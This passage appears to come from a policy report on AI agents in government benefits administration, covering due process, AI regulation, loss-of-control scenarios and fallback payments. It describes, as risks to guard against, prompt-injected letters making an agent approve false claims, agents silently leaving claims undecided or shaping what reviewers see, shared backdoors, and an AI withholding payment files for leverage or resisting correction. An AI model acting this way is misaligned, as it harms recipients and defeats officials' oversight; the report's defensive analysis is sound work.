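Recipients know their own lives, so they can catch errors that staff miss. To get those errors corrected, they need the agency to tell them about the decision, give reasons they can check against the facts, and let them take the case to someone who can change it. Suppose an AI agent misreads a recipient's March income of $150 as $1,500, and the agency closes her claim. A letter that says only "you no longer qualify" gives her little to check, whereas she could quickly find the mistake if it said "your income in March was $1,500".

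In 2016, state-funded home care for Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, fell from eight hours a day to five, according to the news service Context. The only explanation she got was that a nurse's computer had made the decision. She went through months of missed baths and bad food. About 4,000 other people in Arkansas had similar problems.

The explanations an agency sends may not be useful. Berman analysed how Sweden's public employment service explained automated assessments to jobseekers, and found weaknesses in jobseekers' ability to understand and appeal the decisions. An AI system can also write an explanation that is easy to read but false, giving a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

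Appeals mostly miss errors that recipients can't see. A person who receives $1,400 instead of $1,500 may assume the amount is right, particularly if the formula is complicated. A widow who has never heard of survivor benefits won't appeal when she isn't offered them. Few people appeal when they receive too much.

In the silent error described earlier, 40,000 people each lose $100 a month. If 1 percent of them appeal during the year, the agency receives 400 appeals, or about 33 a month. Staff could correct all 400 appeals and still leave 39,600 people underpaid. The appeals would expose the fault only if someone noticed that they had the same cause.

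### Hearings before and after a benefit stops

The timing of an appeal matters because a person with no other income could lose the means to live while waiting to prove that the agency was wrong. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process required New York City to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. Recipients had to be able to appear in person, question adverse witnesses and have an impartial person decide their case.

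Six years later, the court reached a different result for disability insurance. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that the Social Security Administration could stop a man's benefits before a full hearing, as long as he could respond in writing beforehand and have a hearing later. The court weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce an error, and how much an extra safeguard would help
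- what the extra safeguard would cost the government

Disability insurance, unlike welfare, wasn't limited to people in poverty, so the court thought recipients were more likely to have other resources. It also considered medical reports more reliable and easier to judge on paper than the disputed personal facts in many welfare cases. The dissenting justices objected that losing disability benefits could be just as devastating. At the time, people who lost their benefits waited more than a year for a hearing decision. Congress has since let many people keep their disability payments during an appeal if they ask promptly, though they may have to repay the money if they lose.

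The *Mathews* court trusted written medical evidence, but an AI summary of that evidence could leave out a diagnosis, an error the doctor never made. That risk would strengthen the case for letting claimants see and correct the summary before a benefit stops. Full hearings for everyone would still take a lot of staff time. If the invented agency stopped payments to 500 people a day and gave each a two-hour hearing first, each day's hearings would take 1,000 hours, as much staff time as approving all 20,000 record changes.

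### Rules in force and rules still to come

Due process applies whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision. Governments have also added rules for AI and automated decisions, but some of these rules bind few agencies or have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 on high-impact AI | Federal agencies, but not the states | In force, with a compliance deadline of April 3, 2026 |
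| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI | Suppliers and users of AI, including benefits agencies | Law, but these duties start on December 2, 2027 |
| EU data protection law on automated decisions | Organisations that handle personal data | In force since 2018 |
| British data protection law on automated decisions | Organisations that handle personal data | In force, with looser limits after a 2025 act |
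| Australian policy on AI in government | Most federal agencies | In force as policy, not as an act of parliament |
| Andrew Wilkie's social security bill | Would bind Australia's welfare administration | A bill that was not expected to pass |

In the United States, the rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or access to services, even if a person is involved in the process. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to decide who gets federal benefits, who continues to qualify or who has committed fraud.

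Under the OMB memo, an agency must test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. It must also give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". If a system doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace the memo and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of advocacy, so the approach has continued under administrations of both parties.

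The memo has large exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would obstruct critical operations, and small, short pilots are exempt. The memo's definition of AI excludes programs that follow only human-written rules, so it wouldn't cover a federal system like Robodebt. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a recipient can't sue an agency just for ignoring it.

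Compliance has been uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers 28 agencies the outlet contacted around the April deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two uses, which freed them from the requirements. Some of these reclassifications may have corrected earlier mistakes. The Social Security Administration has published a compliance plan under the memo, but a plan is weaker evidence of compliance than test results.

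Whether an AI system falls in the stricter category depends largely on the words "principal basis". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't. A benefits agency could argue the same about a tool that organises medical records for a disability examiner, even though the examiner may never see what the tool left out.

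The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if a public authority intends to use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The people who oversee such a system must be able to override or stop it, and its design must help them stay alert to automation bias. Agencies will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and tell people when high-risk AI makes or helps make decisions about them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027.

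Until then, Europeans rely mostly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. National law can permit such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The rule applies to simple programs as well as AI, so it would cover a scheme like Robodebt. A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a clerk signs it off. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. A fraud score that almost always leads to a suspension could raise the same issue.

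Britain has loosened the rules it inherited from Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can fully automate a wider range of significant decisions if they inform people, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records used in disability claims. The Social Security Act 1998 also lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

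Practice can be more cautious than the law requires. A British public-sector worker interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026) opposed using AI for decisions about benefit payments or claims. Another described a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, but it "called out something completely different". The social worker caught the mistake because she read the summary. Otherwise, the client might have received the wrong care plan.

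Australian law also lets computer programs make social security decisions and treats those decisions as the department's own. The government's AI policy requires agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements about their use of AI. Information Age reports that David Hazlehurst, the head of Services Australia, told a Senate hearing in 2025 that the agency had "no current plans to use AI" to decide entitlements. That position would be easier to change than legislation.

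*Robodebt ghosts loom large as AI use increases* (Jackson and Brown) describes a bill from Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, that would require a human check on automated processes and limit which welfare decisions a computer can make. People who receive a debt notice would be told whether it was automated and have a way to question it. The bill, which lacked government support, would also create a duty of care towards welfare recipients and stop the government from recovering debts more than six years old.

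### Do these rules cover sabotage and loss of control?

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules to prevent inaccurate or unfair decisions, but many also help against sabotage because they apply according to how an AI system affects people, whatever the cause. OMB's memo lists deliberate manipulation of an AI system as a risk, and agencies have to monitor the system's security as well as its performance. This would cover a letter with hidden instructions that make an agent approve a false claim. It would also cover an agent that quietly leaves claims undecided, since the memo includes AI that "silently declines to take an action". The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to resist poisoned training data and manipulated inputs.

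The main gap in the law concerns AI that never makes decisions about individuals. A coding agent could cut every payment by 1 percent without assessing anyone's eligibility, so it would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk category for benefits. An agent that only changes bank account details might also fall outside it, although it could redirect someone's whole income. The American definition is broader because it includes actions as well as decisions, but an agency could still claim that a coding agent's output isn't the principal basis for any payment. General cybersecurity rules apply in both places, but they may not require anyone to assess whether the agent itself is trustworthy.

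Human oversight is also a weaker safeguard when an AI system takes actions itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the established models of oversight assume the system is a classifier, a program that produces a label or score for a person to consider. An agent, however, may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result. If its goals include getting its work approved, it can choose what the reviewer reads.

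Governments have mostly assigned the risk of losing control of AI to institutions other than benefits agencies. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess systemic risks since August 2025, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of those risks. Those developers may know little about how a benefits agency has connected their model to its records. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) describes the country's AI Safety Institute, which tests models and works on the risks of interacting agents, with A$29.4 million in funding over four years. The institute can advise a welfare agency, but benefit recipients cannot appeal to it.

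The OMB memo requires agencies to "safely discontinue" high-impact AI that does not comply. If the system prepares the payment file, discontinuing it safely arguably requires another way to pay people, but the memo's minimum practices don't mention one.

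## Whether a government could take control back

Stopping a faulty AI system helps only if the agency can go on paying people without it. In the worst case, a government would lose control of its benefits payments and fail to regain it for years. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. Recipients cannot go long without their benefits, so a government cannot simply switch the payment system off.
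2. The agency hands the operation of that system to AI.
3. Staff and knowledge shrink until the agency cannot work without the AI.
4. The AI, its supplier or whoever directs it can then resist correction.

If all four are true, officials must either tolerate the system or leave people without money. There is good evidence that people depend on their benefits, but much less evidence that anyone could resist a government for long.

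### Need, automation, lost skills and resistance

Even a short interruption causes hardship. In July 2021 hackers paralysed the computers of Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a rural district in eastern Germany, and residents went without welfare payments. DW's *Rural German district declares disaster after cyberattack* (2021) reports that the district expected to be offline for a week or more and declared a disaster, which gave it access to federal aid. But if a government can pay people another way, it can switch off the payment system without cutting anyone's income.

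Agencies have so far handed little of the payment chain to AI agents, so the argument for the premise about automation is mostly about incentives. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect governments to automate administration because AI systems work around the clock, apply policies more consistently than officials and may cost less in the long run. However, an agency can automate many tasks without giving them all to one system, and the protected design described earlier divides them between systems.

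Staff can also leave for reasons unrelated to AI. *Social Security workers* (Gruenberg, 2026) covers an August press conference where SSA employees said the agency had fewer staff than 15 years earlier. One said that ten people had left for every new hire while DOGE was cutting jobs. Their union wants 20,000 more workers, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, and the article appeared in a partisan labour publication. Still, a short-staffed agency has more reason to rely on automation and fewer people to check it.

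An agency can preserve its staff's ability to work without AI by having them regularly process some cases by hand. Suppose clerks at the hypothetical agency handle 1,000 of the 20,000 daily record changes this way. At ten minutes each, this would occupy about 21 full-time clerks. Processing all 20,000 by hand would take about 417, so the smaller team would preserve the knowledge but could not immediately replace the AI.

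There is little direct evidence that AI systems would resist a government's attempt to take back control. AI models have exceeded their instructions in security tests, but none has kept a government out of its own service. A closer precedent is a government's dependence on an ordinary company that it could not do without.

### South Africa's grants contractor

In 2012 the South African Social Security Agency hired Cash Paymaster Services, a private company, to pay social grants for five years. The country's highest court ruled in 2013 that the award of the contract was invalid, but suspended the ruling so that payments could continue. In November 2015 the agency assured the court that it would take over the payments itself by the end of March 2017, and the court stopped supervising it.

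The assurance was wrong. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's judgment in *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2017) recounts that the responsible officials had known since April 2016 that they would miss the deadline, but told the court only on February 28, 2017, a month before the contract ended. The agency and its minister said no entity other than the existing contractor could pay the grants for the foreseeable future.

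On March 17 the court ordered the agency and the company to keep paying for another 12 months on the same terms. It required progress reports every three months and had the auditor-general and independent experts check the agency's work. A year later it extended the arrangement by six months, but only for about 2.8 million recipients who collected cash, as Creamer Media's *Constitutional Court forced to extend CPS contract* (2018) reports. The extension ran until the end of September 2018, according to BusinessLive's *Constitutional Court extended invalid CPS contract due to Sassa’s ‘lack of diligence’* (2018).

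In this case, a government kept an unlawful contract going for five years because it had no other way to pay people, which is strong evidence that a government can become dependent on a supplier. The case is weaker evidence that a supplier could resist a government's attempt to take control back, because the company had to open its books to auditors and could only ask the national treasury to investigate if it wanted a higher price. A court can compel a company to act because the company has directors and assets. It can't compel an AI system this way, and an order to the system's supplier would achieve little if the supplier were abroad or couldn't control its own model.

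*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence, temporary delegation and a finite interruption of control do not meet this standard. By the same standard, a government that needs five years to replace its payment system has a serious problem but has not permanently lost control.

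### A state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues describe how such dependence could become dangerous without anyone noticing. They use "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an advanced AI system has, or could acquire, enough access, resources and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Officials could create this situation by granting an AI system too much access, or the system could create it by expanding its own access.

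A government could need to take control back because of misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. For example, when users asked the older language models GPT-2 or GPT-3 about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the model explained the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare in its training data. Nobody had predicted this. An agent that mishandled one surname in a similar way would harm a few people, but the same kind of fault in a program that prepares every payment could affect millions.

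Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never malfunction. They conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, and that "every deployment is a roll of the dice". If society becomes vulnerable, they recommend working indefinitely to prevent a loss of control, using emergency plans, testing, monitoring and limits on what the AI can affect.

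How soon a disastrous malfunction is likely to happen depends on the yearly odds. If the chance is 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 39 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it is about 5 percent. The odds could change as the technology improves or as agencies give it more access.

Part of the conclusion follows from the definition of a state of vulnerability, in which a malfunction is enough to cause a loss of control. An agency that can pay people without its AI may not be in that state. If the AI fails, the agency misses some updates and sends out an older payment file. The concept is therefore most useful to officials as a test for any single failure that would leave them unable to pay.

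### States that need people less

Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their report because it is uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues focus on gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their work, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because the state needs them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers can refuse orders, and officials use their own judgment when they apply the law. If AI produced most of the tax revenue and did most of the officials' work, the state would have less reason to heed the public. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI systems to draft laws, carry them out and explain what they meant.

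Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which rely more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes from their citizens. These governments can become more independent of the public and can use the money to keep influential groups loyal. In a benefits system, recipients could lose any say over their payments even if the payments arrived on time and were generous.

The danger grows if AI replaces workers and the state supports them from the profits. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this support would also give the state economic leverage over the people who receive it. Someone who lives entirely on a benefit that an automated agency can stop has much more to lose by protesting than someone who earns a wage.

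Retired people are hard for this account to explain. Most do little paid work, yet many governments pay them substantial pensions, partly because they vote. States can evidently respond to people whose labour they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that the state still needs those workers. No country has yet run without workers, so there is no example that could settle the disagreement.

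### What people in Britain thought

Public opposition might stop a government from becoming dependent on AI in the first place. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested public opinion with a UK survey experiment. The researchers recruited 1,201 people from an online panel, roughly matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198.

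Each participant read three short descriptions of government services, one each on taxes, welfare and bail. For each service, participants were randomly assigned one of five versions. In the welfare version without AI, officials took four to six weeks to process a standard application and sometimes made mistakes. In the favourable AI version, the system took days, applied the rules consistently and caught more fraud.

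The other three versions repeated these benefits, and each added a drawback. In the version about dependency, the agency had laid off many officials, and the remaining staff could barely check the AI's decisions. When the AI made systematic errors with self-employed applicants, nobody had the expertise to find the cause, and returning to human assessment was nearly impossible. In another version, applicants could hardly challenge the AI's decisions, and in the third, nobody could explain them.

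| Welfare version | Trust in government (1 to 7) | Feeling that control is being lost (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 2.97 | 4.24 |
| AI with benefits | 3.64 | 4.47 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.73 | 5.44 |
| AI with benefits, hard to challenge | 2.77 | 5.38 |
| AI with benefits, impossible to explain | 2.57 | 5.58 |

Reading about dependency raised readers' sense of lost control by 1.20 points compared with the version about human officials. In the welfare case, trust fell by 0.24 points, which was not statistically significant, though the fall across all three services together was significant. The favourable version raised the sense of lost control slightly, but this was also not significant for welfare.

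Support for AI depended on what people had read. Across the three services, 45.4 percent of those who read about human officials wanted the government to use more AI, while between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of those who read about one of the drawbacks wanted it to use less. For welfare alone, the statistical model of Wuttke and colleagues implies that reading about dependency raised the share wanting less AI from about 12 percent to about 74 percent.

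The experiment measured participants' opinions after they read hypothetical descriptions in which the agency could no longer manage without AI. Their answers can't show whether any real agency is in that position or how quickly staff lose their skills. The panel also wasn't a random sample of the population.

The results suggest that public opposition might come late. People who read only about the benefits trusted the government more, and real users would probably notice a new system's speed long before they noticed that the experts had gone. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success". By the time the public objected, going back could be expensive.

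### Treasuries, banks and courts

Even an agency that fully depended on AI would not control the whole payment chain. If an AI system took over the Social Security Administration's records, the Treasury could still block payments by refusing the payment file, and courts can order officials to stop or resume payments.

Banks have stopped a large payment provider before. In the third quarter of 2025, internal controls failed at one of the largest providers in Europe, which then passed more than 10 billion euros of unchecked direct debits to German banks. In response, all the big banks in Germany halted the provider's payments, according to KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026). They could do this without repairing the provider's software or knowing why it had failed.

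But a bank can't work out who is entitled to a pension. If the Treasury rejected one weekly file from the invented agency, it would protect $3.75 billion from theft but leave 2.5 million people unpaid. Separate institutions can therefore block a wrong payment much more easily than they can make a correct one. An AI system or supplier could exploit this by refusing to prepare a correct file until it got concessions.

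Separation would also fail if the institutions shared a weakness. The agency, the Treasury and the banks might all use the same AI model, so one backdoor would affect them all. They might also rely on each other's information, as South Africa's court did when it accepted the agency's assurance, or share computers. A paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, cites federal auditors who found that fewer than 10 percent of the government's 100-plus data centres met minimum standards, and that critical services often had no backup site.

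An attempt to take control back would fail in a different way if the person directing the AI also commanded the other institutions. A president who controlled both the benefits agency and the treasury, and who ignored the courts, could use the payment system against opponents. The president could do this without AI, but would need more officials to cooperate.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that checks and balances would hold in the long run, because every institution faces the same pressures to automate and influence over one can weaken another, as when companies lobby governments against the public interest. But they are describing change over many years. If an AI agent at a benefits agency failed next month, the Treasury and the banks could still refuse its payment files.

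### Deciding that it is an emergency

Somebody has to decide when an ordinary fault has become an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Their proposals cover three stages:

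- For detection, governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it, improve their tests and share information, including about computing resources.
- For escalation, developers should set out who must act and hold regular exercises. Governments should consider mandatory reporting of incidents and should protect whistleblowers.
- For containment, developers should prepare measures that are rapid and flexible, and governments should help protect models from theft.

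These proposals are mainly for governments and developers facing a powerful general-purpose system, so a benefits agency would have to adapt them. The invented agency could declare an emergency whenever an AI system reverses a correction by an authorised official, or whenever staff can't explain at least 1 percent of the payments in a batch (25,000 people) the day before release. A threshold that low would cause some false alarms, but an agency that practises its emergency plan can cope with them.

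Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. Ordinary firewalls and malware scanners may not be enough.

### Taking control back step by step

The order of the steps matters, because an agency that gets it wrong may have to repeat the work.

1. **Revoke credentials.** Officials cancel the keys of every AI agent and of any account an agent could have created or changed. The write service then rejects the agents' requests, even from a copy that is still running on the supplier's computers. At least one official needs an account that no AI system can alter.
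2. **Stop the AI.** Staff shut down the agents and their scheduled tasks, and save the logs. If they stopped the agents before cancelling the keys, a forgotten copy or a thief could go on using them.
3. **Restore a trusted record.** Staff find the last backup from before the first bad change, then add later changes that they can confirm from the original requests.
4. **Pay by another method.** The agency sends fallback payments, which it calculates in a simpler way than usual.
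5. **Repair errors.** Staff pay what the agency still owes and work out who received too much.

Restoring the record could take far longer than the first two steps. If the hypothetical agency discovers the problem after six months, staff working at their normal rate would need another six months to recheck the changes. They would have to start paying people long before they finished, using whatever older record they could trust.

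Clean backups don't guarantee a quick recovery either. In October 2023, criminals attacked Südwestfalen-IT, which runs computer systems for German local governments. Südwestfalen-IT (2024) reported that its backups were unharmed and that it had closed all the security gaps while restarting. Even so, the first local services returned only after about two months, according to *Wenn die IT nicht mehr geht*, an article from the Catholic charity Caritas.

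### Repeating last month's payments

The simplest fallback is to pay everyone the same amount as last month, into the same account. The invented agency has 10 million recipients and makes 440,000 record changes a month. Even if each change affected a different person's payment, repeating last month's payments would pay 95.6 percent of recipients, or 9.56 million people, correctly. The real share would be higher, since some changes only update a telephone number and some people have several changes in a month.

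This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Last month's file was sound.
- The 440,000 changes include every new claim, death and other event that should alter a payment.
- Nothing changed for everyone at once. If the law had just raised all benefits by 3 percent, the old file would underpay almost everybody by $45.
- The agency can find the file, and the Treasury and banks can process it, without the AI.

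The first assumption is the most likely to fail when a government is taking back control from an AI system. If the system wrongly stopped payments to 100,000 people two months ago, reusing last month's file would leave them out again. A file from three months ago would include them, but up to 13.2 percent of its payments could be out of date. If the agency keeps several months of files where no AI system can change them, staff can use the latest one and add back anyone who appears in an earlier file but was removed without a documented reason.

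Each additional month of fallback payments could raise the error rate by another 4.4 percentage points, so the method can only substitute for the normal system temporarily.

### Fallback payments after real attacks

Costa Rica has paid public salaries by reusing old payrolls. In April 2022 criminals attacked the finance ministry's computers and cut off access to the payroll system for 88,000 education employees. The Tico Times' *Conti Group hacking affects Costa Rican teachers* (2022) reports that the government paid public employees for the second half of April from the March payroll. Officials drew up the next payroll by hand to reduce errors, but expected to return to old payrolls for the second half of May.

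The attack affected the pay of at least 12,000 educators, or about 13 percent of the ministry's employees. This is roughly three times the invented agency's maximum of 4.4 percent, though the figures aren't directly comparable, because teachers' hours and duties may change more often than pensions. New employees received no pay and had no insurance. The social security fund also couldn't pay sickness benefits to education staff, because these required new certificates that the ministry could no longer produce, and repeating an old payment file doesn't help when a benefit requires new proof.

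MEP's *Circular DVM-PICR-0007-2022* (2022) shows that in May the education ministry's staff still had to design contingency procedures for its transfers of funds, and expected those procedures to involve less automated control. An agency that improvises like this after an attack has to weaken its checks when it is least sure which records are right.

In the German case, existing benefit payments continued after the attack on Südwestfalen-IT, but local offices couldn't process new claims. Caritas doesn't explain how the payments continued. One woman in Brilon was due to receive her first housing benefit two days after the systems went down. She had no money for urgent bills until the charity found her 250 euros, enough to pay for her electricity.

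New claimants fared badly in both countries, because an old file can't include them. An agency could prepare a flat emergency payment for this group. If the invented agency gave $500 each to 50,000 new claimants, it would spend $25 million, less than 0.2 percent of its normal monthly payments. Some of the money would go to people who didn't qualify.

Correcting the errors can take much longer than the emergency itself. At the end of 2022, the education ministry (MEP) had still not told its collections unit what part it would play in recovering overpayments found during reconciliation after the attack, according to the ministry's *Informe de Gestion DR 2022* (2025). The health ministry (Ministerio de Salud) audited its own recovery of such overpayments from April to December of that year. Benefits recipients may already have spent the extra money on rent or food. An agency that uses fallback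 payments should therefore decide in advance which overpayments it will write off, and should show people how it calculated any debt it still wants them to repay.
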